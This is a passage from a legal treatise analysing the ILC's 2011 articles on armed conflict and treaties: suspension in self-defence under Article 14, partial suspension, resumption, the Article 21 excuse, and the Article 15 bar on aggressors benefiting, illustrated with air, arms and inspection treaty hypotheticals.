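A state that waits too long to suspend a treaty may lose the right to do so. Under Article 12, a state can no longer suspend a treaty because of a war if, knowing the facts, it has expressly agreed that the treaty continues or has accepted this by its conduct. The 2008 draft did not require knowledge of the facts. The ILC added that requirement in 2011 and took "facts" to include both the war's existence and its practical effects on the treaty. A victim that continues making payments to its attacker during the confused first week should therefore keep its right to suspend. If it is still making them a year later,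 it will have trouble claiming that they were incompatible with its defence from the start.

Article 12 may not cover suspension in self-defence. Its text refers to any suspension "as a consequence of an armed conflict", which seems to include one under Article 14. But the ILC's commentary links the rights that a state can lose to the "preceding articles", and Article 14 comes later. A victim could therefore argue that it never loses its right to suspend through delay. Other states would find that hard to accept if they had relied for years on the victim's performance of the treaty.

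### Suspending part of a treaty

Under Article 11, suspension because of war normally affects the whole treaty. A state may suspend some clauses alone only if they are separable in their application, they were not an essential basis of the other parties' consent, and continuing with the remainder would not be unjust. The United States had proposed the last condition for the Vienna Convention, because a state might drop some provisions and insist on others in a way that was very unfair to its partners.

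Under Article 14, a state defending itself may suspend a treaty only so far as the treaty hinders its defence, so if one clause causes the problem, the state may suspend only that clause. This conflicts with Article 11 when the clause fails one of that article's tests for suspending a clause alone. Suppose a country lets its neighbour's navy use a port, and in return its boats may fish in the neighbour's waters. The neighbour attacks, and the victim closes the port. The fishing clause does not hinder the victim's defence, so Article 14 does not let the victim suspend it. But access to the port was the reason the neighbour signed, so under Article 11 the port clause cannot be suspended alone. Read literally, the two articles leave the victim no lawful way to close the port.

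The ILC can hardly have intended this. It described Article 11 as moderating the effect of Articles 4 to 7, which suggests it did not have self-defence in mind. Against an attacker, Article 14 should prevail as the more specific rule, so the victim may close the port and keep fishing. If the navy belonged to a neutral state, it would be fairer to treat the two clauses as a single bargain and suspend both. Escarameia had already questioned the Vienna Convention's preference for suspending whole treaties, and wondered whether suspending only part of a treaty was the usual practice in wartime.

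Arms treaties are a difficult case for partial suspension. In the International Law Commission's 2007 debate, Chusei Yamada, who had helped to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, said he did not believe its parties would allow intrusive inspections in wartime and did not know whether the ban on producing or possessing the weapons would continue. Vargas Carreño thought states could suspend the inspection clauses of such treaties but should keep the bans. Each party would then have to trust its enemy to obey the bans without inspections, and a court might well find this unjust under Article 11.

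### When the suspension ends

Article 13 allows any party to call for the resumption of a suspended treaty after the conflict, and whether the treaty resumes depends on the factors in Article 6. The ILC's commentary confines this rule to treaties suspended under Article 6. On that reading, no rule governs the resumption of a treaty suspended under Article 14, although the text of Article 13 covers any treaty suspended "as a consequence of an armed conflict".

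The states could always agree to resume the treaty. But if resuming it required agreement, either side could prevent it. A victim could make a temporary suspension permanent by refusing, even though Article 14 gives it no right to leave permanently.

Article 14 allows a state to suspend a treaty only while it is exercising self-defence, and only so far as the treaty hinders that defence. This suggests that once either condition fails, the state has to perform again, whether or not the other parties ask. Fitzmaurice similarly wrote that justified non-performance "looks towards" a return to performance as soon as the cause has gone. Marcelo Vázquez-Bermúdez argued in 2007 for a general presumption that suspended treaties resume automatically after a war. The ILC did not write this presumption into Article 13, but the conditions in Article 14 have a similar effect.

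This answer leaves the date uncertain. A ceasefire may not end self-defence if enemy troops still hold part of the victim's territory, and lawyers disagree about how long an occupied state can claim to be defending itself. A treaty may also stop hindering the defence months before the fighting ends. Article 9 does not require a notice of resumption, but a careful state would send one, because otherwise its partners cannot tell whether it is still suspending the treaty or has started to breach it.

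### An air treaty from attack to resumption

Countries A, B and C have an air treaty. It opens routes between them, lets their airlines cross one another's territory, requires them to share radar data on civil flights, and recognizes one another's pilot licences. It provides for arbitration but does not mention war. (The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation does: its Article 89 leaves states affected by a war free to act.)

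On 1 May, B's missiles hit A's airfields and its troops cross the border. A fights back, closes its airspace within the hour and reports to the Security Council that evening. The next day it sends notices to C and, through a neutral embassy, to B. It suspends the routes, the overflight rights and the radar data towards B, all of which could help B find targets. For C, it suspends only flights over A's eastern provinces, where the fighting is. A continues to recognize pilot licences because they have no bearing on the war.

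Both notices take effect when they arrive on 3 May. They do not cover the first two days, so for those days A has to argue that closing its airspace was itself a lawful act of self-defence.

A might have been able to suspend some flights without Article 14. One government had proposed adding transport treaties, such as air agreements, to the ILC's list of treaties that survive war. Caflisch preferred to leave them to the general criteria, because much depended on whether the fighting reached the territory where the treaty applied. Under Article 6, A would have a strong case for suspending flights in the east. Its case would be weaker in the west, where there is no fighting, and there it would rely on Article 14 to keep B's aircraft out.

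On 20 May, C objects that the closed zone is larger than necessary. The two countries negotiate, and in June A opens a corridor for C's cargo planes. B also objects, claiming that A attacked first. Nobody settles that dispute during the war, and A continues the suspension at its own legal risk. A also rejects B's offer to restore a few civilian flights. Agreeing to a new timetable would have suggested that the routes were compatible with A's defence, and A might have lost the right to suspend them.

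By September, the front has moved away from the northern part of the closed zone. C's flights there would no longer hinder A's defence, so A must allow them again, although the war continues further south.

In November, B's troops withdraw completely and the fighting stops. A is no longer exercising self-defence, so its right to suspend under Article 14 ends towards both countries. A's eastern airports are still in ruins, so it cannot yet receive flights there. Impossibility of performance, a separate ground under Article 18, may excuse A until it has repaired the runways.

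B now wants the radar data again. A does not trust B and would rather wait until spring. A can ask B to agree to a delay, or look for another ground for suspension in the Vienna Convention. If A withholds the data without either, B can take it to arbitration under the treaty for breach.

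## When an obligation is incompatible with self-defence

In the air treaty example, A could easily show that sharing radar data was incompatible with its defence. Most obligations are harder to classify. Article 14 does not define "incompatible", and the only concrete example in the International Law Commission's commentary is of treaties that a defender must keep, the Geneva Conventions.

"Incompatible" could mean at least three things. The ILC did not set them out, so the division and labels here are analysis, not law. Under the impossibility reading, an obligation is incompatible with self-defence only if a state that performs it cannot defend itself at all. Under the blocked-measure reading, it is enough that the obligation stops a particular measure that is a necessary and proportionate response to the attack. Under the disadvantage reading, it is enough that performing the obligation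 leaves the state at a disadvantage in the war.

Suppose a treaty bars a country from placing artillery within 20 kilometres of a river, and an enemy starts to cross. On the impossibility reading, the country may not suspend the treaty if it can hold a line further back. On the blocked-measure reading, it may suspend the treaty if it needs artillery near the river to stop the crossing. On the disadvantage reading, it may suspend the treaty even if artillery further back would also stop the crossing but would use more shells.

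### What the text and commentary favour

The impossibility reading is hard to reconcile with the ILC's explanation of the article. The ILC wanted to stop an aggressor from depriving the attacked state of its right to defend itself "in whole or in part". Treaties seldom remove the whole right, so a rule confined to that case would almost never apply. Article 14 also lacks the stricter wording that the ILC used elsewhere. Article 18 refers to "supervening impossibility of performance", and the ILC's 2001 articles on state responsibility let a state plead necessity only if breaking a rule is "the only way" to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.

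The disadvantage reading has some support in the wider law on war and treaties. The International Law Commission cites a 1951 American case, *Meyer's Estate*, in which the court considered whether enforcing certain treaties was incompatible with the government's policy or the nation's safety. By that standard, a government at war could call almost any burden incompatible. But that standard applies to any state at war, whereas Article 14 allows only a state acting in self-defence to suspend a treaty, and only insofar as the treaty's operation is incompatible with "the exercise of that right". A state exercises self-defence by taking necessary and proportionate action against the attack, and the Charter does not entitle it to fight on the best possible terms.

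The blocked-measure reading fits those words best. It also matches how the Institute of International Law used "incompatible" in Article 8 of its 1985 resolution. Under that article, a state that complies with a Security Council decision on a threat to peace must end or suspend any treaty incompatible with the decision, which presumably means a treaty the state cannot perform while obeying the Council. The comparison is imperfect because a state must obey the Council but is only permitted to defend itself. A lawyer for the attacker could argue that the victim can always keep its treaty by not defending itself. But then no treaty would ever be incompatible with self-defence, and Article 14 would have no effect.

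In its notes on waterways, the ILC added that the right of self-defence may limit how treaties on the status of certain waterways apply. A country that has promised to keep a canal open to all ships could close it to an attacker's warships. On the blocked-measure reading, the country probably could not close the canal to every cargo ship bound for the attacker's ports.

### Four obligations

The table shows when a defender could suspend each of four obligations.

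| Obligation | Impossibility reading | Blocked-measure reading | Disadvantage reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep military aircraft out of a border strip | Only if it has no other defence | If the attack comes through the strip | Almost always |
| Supply the attacker with fuel | Only if the supply makes resistance hopeless | For fuel that the attacker's forces use | Almost always |
| Share data on force positions | Only if exposure makes resistance hopeless | For current positions and planned movements | Almost always |
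| Do without a class of weapon that the attacker uses | Only if no other weapon offers any defence | If no permitted weapon can do a necessary job | Almost always |

Sending fighters to shoot down bombers over the border strip is an obvious measure of self-defence, and the treaty forbids it. Under the impossibility reading, the victim might still have to keep its fighters out because it could fire from the ground. If the enemy attacks only by sea, 400 kilometres away, the victim has no right to suspend the treaty under the blocked-measure reading. It probably does have that right under the disadvantage reading, because patrols along the quiet border would give earlier warning of a second attack.

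The fuel obligation is a problem for the blocked-measure reading. Closing a valve is not a use of force, and some lawyers think that self-defence covers only force. If only military measures counted, the victim would have to keep fuelling the tanks that were shelling it, which Article 14 is meant to prevent. The wording of Article 14 allows a better answer because it refers to the treaty's *operation*, and delivering diesel to an army works directly against the force the victim is using to stop it. The reading therefore has to cover obligations that defeat a defensive measure as well as those that forbid one.

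It is harder to say the same of gas that heats homes in the attacker's cities. Cutting it off would put pressure on the attacker's government but would not stop its tanks. Because of the words "insofar as", the victim could suspend the diesel deliveries but would have to continue supplying the gas, unless it had another ground for stopping. On the disadvantage reading, it could suspend both.

Neighbours that fear a surprise attack sometimes agree to tell each other where their troops are. If one of them attacks, the other has to hide its brigades, which it cannot do while reporting their positions every month. It can still report how many tanks it owned last year, because that total doesn't show where the tanks are. The disadvantage reading would let it suspend both reports, because an enemy gains something from almost any information. If the treaty has other parties, the victim may have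 to withhold current positions from them too, in case one of them passes the data on.

Suppose a treaty bans ground-launched missiles with a range above 500 kilometres, and an attacker that never joined it fires such missiles every night. On the blocked-measure reading, the victim may have them too only if it shows that it needs them for something it is entitled to do and cannot do with the weapons it is allowed. It can probably show this if the launchers are 700 kilometres away and its aircraft cannot reach them, but probably not if its aircraft destroy launchers every week. On the disadvantage reading, it is enough that the attacker has a useful weapon and the victim does not.

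### Acts today and capabilities next year

An attacked state that a treaty keeps out of its own border strip needs its aircraft there immediately. If it has never built a long-range missile, it may need eighteen months to design, test and produce one, and by then the war may be over. Article 14 gives the right to a state "exercising" self-defence, and a state designing a missile is not exercising it in quite the same sense as one whose pilot is intercepting a bomber.

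A delayed effect on defence should not by itself rule out suspension, though. Wars can last for years, and a country that opens a new shell factory only when its shells run out has waited too long. If a treaty caps shell production and the country will exhaust its stocks next winter, the cap already interferes with its defence. The country should be able to suspend the cap now for the shells it will need then.

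The longer a measure takes to become useful, the more the victim has to prove. If it needs the measure today, it can point to the attack. For a weapon due in eighteen months, it has to show that the war will probably still be going on, that the weapon would help to repel this attack rather than a future one, and that no permitted alternative will be ready by then. This is easy to show for shells that its guns fire every day but nearly impossible for a submarine due in six years. Only the disadvantage reading would clearly release the victim from a limit on submarines. A cap on the computing used to train an AI system could raise the same difficulty if the system's military use was a year or more away.

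Another reason to ask for more proof is that the country has to return to the treaty's limits if the war ends early. An overflight leaves nothing to undo, whereas after a missile programme the country can scrap its launchers, but its engineers will still know how to build more.

### Excusing a breach instead of suspending the treaty

A state that has not suspended a treaty may still be able to rely on Article 21 of the ILC's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which excuses lawful measures of self-defence. Lawful self-defence does not breach the ban on force, so the rule concerns other obligations that the state's military action may breach.

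Federica Paddeu's *Self-Defence as a Circumstance Precluding Wrongfulness* traces this version of the rule to James Crawford, the last special rapporteur on the project. The ILC's 1980 draft had dealt only with the ban on force. Crawford pointed out that a defending state might also trespass on the aggressor's territory, interfere in its internal affairs or disrupt its trade in breach of a commercial treaty. Such breaches would not have mattered in earlier centuries, because a state of war displaced the peacetime law between enemies. Today, states that fight each other remain formally at peace and bound by their treaties.

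The United States relied on Article 21 in *Oil Platforms* (2003). Iran had complained to the ICJ that American attacks on its offshore oil platforms breached a 1955 treaty guaranteeing freedom of commerce. Iran accepted that lawful self-defence would excuse the breach but denied that the attacks were lawful. Instead of applying Article 21, the Court used the law of self-defence to interpret a security exception in the treaty. Paddeu thinks the Court misunderstood the argument. Still, two hostile litigants agreed on the rule, which is decent evidence that states accept it.

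Suspending a treaty releases both sides from performing it. If the victim relies on Article 21 instead, both sides remain bound, and the victim's failure to perform is excused only so far as self-defence justifies the particular act. This can suit the victim better, because if it leaves the agreement on the shared gulf in operation and sends its ships in to fight off a landing, the attacker's entry is still wrongful but its own is not.

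A state with a valid excuse therefore does not need to suspend a treaty to take isolated military action against its attacker. Suspension is more useful when the state will not perform for months, because the other parties then know what to expect. It matters most when those parties are at peace, because it is unsettled whether Article 21 covers obligations owed to them. Paddeu applies the article to obligations owed to the aggressor, and the ILC's 1980 draft excluded obligations owed to third states from the excuse. Fitzmaurice's 1959 draft, however, excused non-performance only towards third states, so a defender that wants relief from a weapons ban with a hundred neutral parties would be unwise to depend on Article 21.

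### How far Article 21 reaches

Lawyers also disagree about which acts Article 21 excuses. Paddeu argues that it covers only breaches that lawful force causes incidentally, such as the loss of trade when a navy attacks a port. She reasons that self-defence is an exception to the ban on force, so it cannot cover conduct outside that ban. On her view, a state that imposes an embargo or withholds data needs another legal basis. It could suspend the treaty under Article 14 or on another ground, such as a fundamental change of circumstances. It could also take countermeasures by temporarily withholding performance in response to the other state's wrongful act.

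Paddeu reports that Théodore Christakis and Karine Bannelier think Article 21 covers measures short of force. They argue that lawful defensive force needs no further justification, so the article's only possible role is to excuse other measures.

Much of Paddeu's evidence comes from the Falklands war of 1982. After Argentina invaded the islands, Britain, other European Community states, Australia and Canada banned Argentine imports, and implicitly conceded that the bans affected Argentina's trade rights. They did not plead self-defence for the bans, although one Canadian minister came close, and Belgium, speaking for the Community, appeared to rely on countermeasures. West Germany suspended its aviation agreement with Argentina under a right in the agreement itself. But Britain did plead self-defence for the 200-mile exclusion zone it declared around the islands, which restricted freedom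 of navigation on the high seas. The ICJ made a similar distinction in *Nicaragua*. It considered self-defence as an excuse for the mining of Nicaragua's ports and rejected it on the facts, but it examined the American trade embargo only under the treaty between the two countries.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a government that can rely on a treaty clause has little reason to argue about self-defence. When the governments justified the import bans, they also referred to their "inherent right", the Charter's phrase for self-defence, and some scholars have taken this as a claim of self-defence.

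Paddeu's argument from logic also leads to an odd result. A victim could rely on Article 21 if it bombed the attacker's fuel depot in breach of a commercial treaty, but not if it closed the pipeline that filled the depot. Israel similarly defended its West Bank barrier by arguing that a state entitled to use force must also be entitled to take milder measures. Judge Rosalyn Higgins rejected this argument in a separate opinion in 2004. Paddeu answers that the milder measure may be lawful on another ground, but she also notes that lawyers do not regard the 2011 articles as customary law. If she is right about both Article 21 and the status of the 2011 articles, a victim that closes the pipeline cannot safely rely on either ILC rule, and would do better to justify the closure as a countermeasure.

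The disagreement matters for weapons treaties because making a weapon is not a use of force. On the narrow view, Article 21 might excuse a defender for firing a banned missile at its attacker, but not for building it. To build the missile lawfully, the defender would have to suspend the production ban or find another legal ground.

### Obligations that bind even a defender

Crawford wanted Article 21 to exclude obligations that states intend as a "definitive constraint even to States in armed conflict". He took the idea from the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the court called them obligations of "total restraint". The ILC rejected a separate paragraph on the point and covered it in the commentary instead. Crawford explained that the word "lawful" in Article 21 already covers such obligations, so a measure that breaches one is not lawful self-defence. The main examples are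 humanitarian law and certain human rights. Article 14 leads to much the same result because it is subject to Articles 6 and 7.

Weapons treaties are harder to classify. A ban on using a weapon would be almost pointless if it lapsed in wartime. A ban on making or owning one also has peacetime purposes, such as avoiding an expensive arms race, so a defender has a better case for suspending it. Some treaties ban use, production and possession together. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce or use such weapons. Despite this very clear wording, even Yamada, one of the convention's negotiators, was unsure in 2007 whether its production ban would continue in war. Ukraine has since suspended a mine ban that contains the same phrase.

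### The disadvantage reading and arms control

Arms control treaties keep each party weaker than it could be. A country limited to 200 missile launchers is at a disadvantage when a rival with 400 attacks it, and at some disadvantage even against a rival with 200. On the disadvantage reading, a defender could therefore suspend almost any arms limit as soon as a war began, and the words "insofar as" would exclude almost nothing. Since both sides usually claim to be the defender, both would suspend the limits. Knowing this, governments would be reluctant to destroy weapons under a treaty that a rival could suspend by alleging an attack, and they might keep their factories ready in case that happened.

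The reply to this objection is that Article 14 is meant to protect a defender held to 200 launchers while its attacker builds 400. A defender can lose a war because of a disadvantage that large.

That defender deserves relief but can get it without the disadvantage reading. If the attacker is a party to the treaty and builds 400 launchers, it has committed a material breach, which is a separate ground for suspension. If the attacker never joined, and the victim needs more launchers to stop the attack, the limit blocks a necessary measure. The only defender still bound is one that can repel the attack with 200 launchers but would prefer to have more. Nothing in the ILC's explanation suggests that it meant to release that state. But in the first months of a war, a government may not know which of these defenders it is, and it risks more by wrongly keeping the limit than by wrongly suspending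 it.

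## The bar on benefit to an aggressor

An attacker may want to leave a treaty as much as its victim does. A state that has invaded its neighbour might want to expel the neighbour's arms inspectors or stop extraditing wanted criminals, and under Articles 3 to 7 alone it could cite the war it started as grounds for doing so. Article 15 is meant to prevent that. When Lucius Caflisch presented the rule to the International Law Commission in 2010, he summed it up with a French proverb meaning roughly that ill-gotten gains never benefit anyone.

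The bar applies only if a state that has committed aggression terminates, withdraws from or suspends a treaty because of the war its aggression caused, and would benefit from doing so.

### What counts as aggression

Article 39 of the Charter, on the Security Council's powers, refers to aggression but does not define it. The General Assembly defined it in resolution 3314 of 14 December 1974. The general definition covers one state's use of armed force against another's sovereignty, territory or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the Charter. It does not cover threats or trade embargoes.

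Article 3 of the resolution lists seven acts that qualify, with or without a declaration of war:

- invading or attacking another state's territory, occupying it, or annexing any of it by force
- bombarding its territory or using any weapons against it
- blockading its ports or coasts
- attacking its land, sea or air forces, or its marine and air fleets
- using troops stationed there by agreement in breach of the agreement, or keeping them there after it ends
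- letting another state use one's own territory to commit aggression against a third
- sending armed bands or mercenaries whose attacks are as grave as the acts above, or having a substantial part in their attacks

The Security Council may add to the list of acts that count as aggression. The list already covers more than the everyday meaning of the word. A government that lends an airbase for another state's invasion may itself be an aggressor, and so may lose the right to drop its treaties because of that war.

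Under Article 2 of the resolution, the first use of armed force in breach of the Charter is *prima facie* evidence of aggression, sufficient unless other circumstances outweigh it. The Council may still decide that there was no aggression, for example because the acts were not grave enough. The presumption is of limited help because it applies only to force that breaches the Charter. A state that fires first and claims to have forestalled an imminent attack will deny that the presumption applies.

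In the International Law Commission's 2006 debate, one speaker warned that the definition of aggression in resolution 3314 was "full of provisos" about its effect on the Charter. Under the main one, Article 6, nothing in the definition enlarges or diminishes the Charter's scope, including its rules on when force is lawful. The definition therefore cannot settle whether a state was acting in self-defence, which is usually what the two sides dispute. In 2010, Shinya Murase still thought that there was no sufficiently clear definition of aggression. But states evidently thought the resolution's wording clear enough for criminal trials, since, as Murase also noted, they had agreed by consensus a few weeks earlier to copy it into the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court.

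Article 5 of the resolution is the best authority for the aggressor bar, although the ILC's commentary does not mention it. Under Article 5, no territorial acquisition or "special advantage resulting from aggression" is lawful, and escaping an inconvenient treaty is arguably such an advantage.

### Why the bar stops at aggression

Article 2(4) of the Charter bans far more than aggression. In 2010, Caflisch defended the narrower scope of Article 15 by pointing out that Article 39 of the Charter and the Rome Statute both use the concept of aggression. He also said Article 15 should remain limited to states that commit armed aggression and then try to avoid their treaty obligations.

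The second argument restates the limit without justifying it. The comparison with the Rome Statute is also fairly weak, because a court that can imprison a leader needs a high threshold, whereas Article 15 only holds a state to promises it has already made. A better reason for the limit is that minor unlawful force is common. If any such incident triggered the bar, a state whose patrol had fired a few shots across a border could lose its right to suspend treaties, even if the other side then turned the incident into a war.

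The limit still leaves a gap. Suppose a government sends commandos into a neighbouring country to seize a fugitive. They fight the local police, a dozen people die, and the two armies exchange fire for a week. The raid is unlawful, but the Council might well not consider it grave enough to be aggression. If the first government then cites the fighting as a reason to suspend its extradition treaty with the neighbour, Article 15 does not stop it. The neighbour would have to rely on Articles 3 to 7.

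One sentence in the commentary makes this limit less clear. In it, the International Law Commission summarised its chosen wording as a reference to "armed force in violation of the Charter", which, read alone, describes the wider rule the Commission had declined to adopt. A lawyer for the neighbour could quote that sentence, along with a delegation's remark, recorded by the UN Secretariat, that illegal force short of aggression is not necessarily exempt from the bar. The argument would be hard to win because the article itself uses the word "aggression".

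### The three steps and their link to the war

Article 15 must cover partial suspension, although it does not repeat the phrase "in whole or in part" from Article 14. Otherwise an aggressor could avoid the bar by suspending everything except the preamble. Article 15 does not cover a decision to let a fixed-term treaty expire, or a refusal after the war to revive a treaty that had ended. It also does not stop an aggressor from insisting that its victim keep performing a treaty, a problem that Article 14 addresses.

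The bar applies only when the aggressor terminates, withdraws from or suspends a treaty as a consequence of an armed conflict that results from its aggression, so it does not cover later, unrelated wars. If a third country joins the war to help an invaded neighbour, that fighting also results from the aggression, and the bar should cover the invader's treaties with the third country too.

The wording of Article 15 fits less well when the aggression comes in the middle of a war. Suppose a country repels an invasion, then occupies and annexes the invader's northern province. Resolution 3314 lists annexation by force as an act of aggression. The country can no longer rely on Article 14, because it has stopped defending itself. But the war began before the annexation and did not result from it, so on a literal reading Article 15 does not apply either. A court could treat the fighting after the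 annexation as a separate conflict, but it would then have to decide when that conflict began.

### What counts as a benefit

The commentary never defines benefit, even though the ILC explained that the article's title deliberately emphasises it. Under the widest possible definition, an aggressor benefits whenever leaving a treaty relieves it of any obligation. Under a narrower one, it benefits only if it can fight better without the treaty, after allowing for what it loses by leaving. A third definition could compare the two sides, so that the aggressor benefits if leaving hurts it less than it hurts the victim.

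An aggressor might suspend an extradition treaty and keep 30 suspects wanted by the victim's courts, while the victim keeps five wanted by the aggressor's. On the widest definition the aggressor has benefited, because it no longer has to hand anyone over. It has gained nothing militarily, unless one of the 30 has military skills, such as a missile engineer. It has benefited relative to the victim, because it has lost five prosecutions and the victim has lost 30. If the numbers were reversed, the comparison would favour the victim, and on that definition the aggressor could suspend the treaty.

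Suspending a trade treaty usually harms both countries. Suppose it costs the aggressor 1 per cent of its national income and the victim 8 per cent. The aggressor no longer has to admit the victim's goods at low tariffs, which is a benefit under the widest definition. Under the military definition, the result depends on the goods. If the aggressor's army was buying engine parts from the victim, suspension weakens it, and the bar does not apply. Comparing the two sides again shows a benefit, because the victim loses more, although the aggressor is poorer than before. The weakness of this comparison is that a large aggressor could almost never suspend a trade treaty with a small victim, while a small aggressor could usually suspend one with a large victim, for reasons that have little to do with the wrong either had committed.

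An inspection treaty might let each side visit the other's missile bases 12 times a year. An aggressor that suspends it can keep inspectors out but can no longer inspect the victim's bases. If the aggressor has good satellites, it gains more from hiding its launchers than it loses by giving up the visits, so it makes a net military gain. If the victim has the better satellites, the aggressor makes a net loss. Comparing the two sides gives almost the same answers, because in a war between two countries a military gain for one is normally a loss for the other. The two narrower definitions therefore differ mainly for treaties like the first two, which have no direct military purpose.

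None of the three definitions fits the text perfectly. Article 15 refers to the benefit "of that State" and does not mention military gain or the victim's position. The widest definition would make the condition pointless, because leaving a treaty always relieves a state of something. The commentary also accepts that an aggressor might not benefit. However, Caflisch said in 2010 that the aim was to prevent an aggressor from using a war it had provoked to free itself from its treaty obligations, which is close to the widest definition.

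A tribunal could reconcile these points by treating relief from an obligation as evidence of benefit and letting the aggressor prove that, on balance, it lost by leaving the treaty. The tribunal would weigh military, economic and political effects, and any pressure that leaving put on the victim. A government at war seldom leaves a treaty that serves its interests, so this burden of proof would rarely be unfair. The ILC did not propose this solution, but Article 15 does not rule it out.

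The choice matters most where the ordinary rules give a treaty little protection. The annex to the 2011 articles does not include extradition or inspection treaties among those presumed to survive war. It lists treaties of friendship, commerce and navigation, but Caflisch gives commercial treaties as an example of agreements that may lapse or be suspended because of their nature. For all three kinds of treaty, an aggressor might have a reasonable argument under Article 6, and Article 15 could be the only rule that defeats it.

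### Who decides, and what happens to the notice

The Security Council decides whether a state has committed aggression, and it seldom finds that one has. The Council or a judge or arbitrator may assess whether the aggressor would benefit, but a judge or arbitrator needs jurisdiction, which usually has to come from a clause in the treaty itself or from a general agreement to settle disputes. Where no judge or arbitrator has jurisdiction, the victim depends on the Council for both findings.

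The commentary is inconsistent about which benefit counts. In one place the test is whether the state benefits "from the aggression", and in another it is whether the state benefits from terminating, withdrawing from or suspending the treaty. The two tests can give different results. An invader that has captured an oil field has profited from its aggression, but it may have gained nothing by suspending an extradition treaty. Article 15 refers to the effect of leaving or suspending the treaty, so the oil field should not count.

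Article 15 and its commentary are similarly inconsistent about when benefit should be judged. The article applies if the effect "would be" to the state's benefit, which suggests a forecast on the day of the notice, but the commentary refers to an aggressor that "has benefited". Suppose an aggressor suspends a trade treaty expecting to cripple its victim, and the victim finds new markets within a month. The suspension would be judged beneficial to the aggressor on the day of the notice but not a year later. The forecast is the better test, because otherwise the suspension would be allowed on the ground that the aggressor's plan had failed.

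If the Council finds aggression and the assessor finds a benefit, the aggressor's notification under Article 9 has no effect, unless the treaty has its own rules on the matter. The treaty has remained in operation throughout. If the aggressor sent notice in March and turned away inspectors in April, June and August, each refusal was a breach. The general law on state responsibility determines whether it owes compensation. One government raised the responsibility of a state whose war, against the other parties' wishes, stops a treaty from operating, but Caflisch preferred to keep the subject out of the project.

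Before the Council acts, the position is unclear. According to the commentary, from the moment of the aggression, a state that its victim calls an aggressor may no longer claim the right to leave a treaty if leaving would benefit it. But the commentary also allows the state to act under Article 4 and the following articles until there is a finding, and describes the interval as "limbo". The two passages are compatible if the ordinary rules apply provisionally and a later finding takes effect from the date of the notice. In the meantime, the victim cannot use Article 15 to make the aggressor perform.

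### Ways around the bar

Many treaties allow a party to leave after giving notice. Arms control treaties commonly require three or six months' notice and a statement that extraordinary events have jeopardized the state's supreme interests. If a government gives such notice in January and invades in August, it has not left because of the war, so Article 15 does not apply, even if it later looks obvious that the government planned the withdrawal and the invasion together.

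Notice given after the invasion is harder to assess. If the clause requires no reasons, the aggressor need not mention the war, and its opponents would have to prove that the war was the cause. If the clause requires extraordinary events and the aggressor cites the fighting, it is withdrawing as a consequence of the war, and the bar should apply. The exception for treaties that set out "particular rules in that regard" complicates this. It could cover any withdrawal clause, which would let the aggressor use the clause freely, or only clauses that deal with notices given in wartime or by an aggressor. The narrower meaning is preferable, because withdrawal clauses are so common that the wider one would defeat much of the article.

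Article 18 preserves other grounds for leaving a treaty, such as material breach, impossibility of performance and a fundamental change of circumstances. The ILC included it so that nobody would infer that war excludes the ordinary rules. In 2010, Caflisch agreed to add the treaty's own provisions to the examples. The final text omits them, but its list is not exhaustive.

The Vienna Convention bars most aggressors from two of these routes. Under its Articles 61 and 62, a state may not rely on impossibility or a fundamental change of circumstances that results from its own breach of an obligation to another party. An invader that destroys a shared dam, for example, cannot plead that the dam no longer exists. In some ways this rule gives better protection than Article 15, because it requires no Security Council finding or proof of benefit and applies to unlawful force that falls short of aggression.

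Material breach is a more promising route for an aggressor. If the victim had hidden missiles from inspectors for years before the war, the invasion does not cancel that breach of the treaty, and the aggressor would have a legitimate ground for suspension that did not arise from the war. Its case is much weaker if the victim stopped admitting inspectors only after the invasion. The refusal is no breach if Article 14 justified it. Even if the victim made a mistake, such as failing to give notice, the ICJ's 1997 judgment in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case counts against the aggressor. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The Court held that Hungary could not rely on the diversion to end the treaty, because its own earlier wrongful conduct had prejudiced its right to do so.

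The Security Council could close all of these routes by ordering an aggressor to keep its obligations or accept new ones. Its binding decisions prevail over other treaties, and Article 75 of the Vienna Convention preserves treaty obligations that measures under the Charter create for an aggressor. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council required it to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles under international supervision.

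### When the victim's suspension frees the aggressor

An aggressor may have no need to leave a treaty if its victim suspends it first. As in the example of the shared gulf, suspension under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention releases both sides from performing the treaty towards each other. If the victim suspends an inspection treaty under Article 14 to hide its own launchers, the aggressor may therefore turn away the victim's inspectors too. Article 15 would have barred the aggressor from achieving this by its own notice, but the aggressor has not terminated, withdrawn from or suspended the treaty.

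The victim can try to avoid this result by suspending only its own duty to admit inspectors. Article 14 allows suspension only "insofar as" the treaty's operation is incompatible with self-defence. Visits to the victim's bases are incompatible with its defence, but the victim's visits to the aggressor's bases are not, and may even help it. On this argument, the aggressor's duty to admit inspectors remains in operation because nobody has suspended it.

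The aggressor would reply that the visits were a single exchange, since no government would have agreed to be inspected without the right to inspect, and that Article 11 of the 2011 articles does not let the victim split it. It would add that suspension cannot be one-sided, because Article 72 of the Vienna Convention releases both parties from whatever is suspended. This second argument is weaker, because each state's duty to admit inspectors can be a separate obligation even if both duties are in the same clause. The Article 11 argument is serious, but the test in that article includes whether it would be unjust to continue with the rest of the treaty, and a tribunal might have little sympathy for an aggressor's claim of injustice.

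A tribunal could also decline to extend Article 72 this far. Caflisch applied the article by analogy, and an analogy should not produce a result that Article 15 was written to prevent. But Article 15 bars specific steps by the aggressor, not every benefit from a suspended treaty, and Article 72 is the ordinary rule on suspension. A cautious government should assume that a suspension will release its enemy too. If that would be worse than continuing to perform, it can keep the treaty in operation and rely on self-defence to excuse individual breaches. Article 72 also allows the parties to write a different rule into the treaty.

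### What the aggressor owes the other parties

Under a multilateral treaty, a suspension between the victim and the aggressor does not release the aggressor from its duties to the other parties. Article 5 of the Institut de Droit International's 1985 resolution provides that a war between some parties does not by itself suspend the treaty between the warring states and the other parties. Article 3 of the 2011 articles has the same effect.

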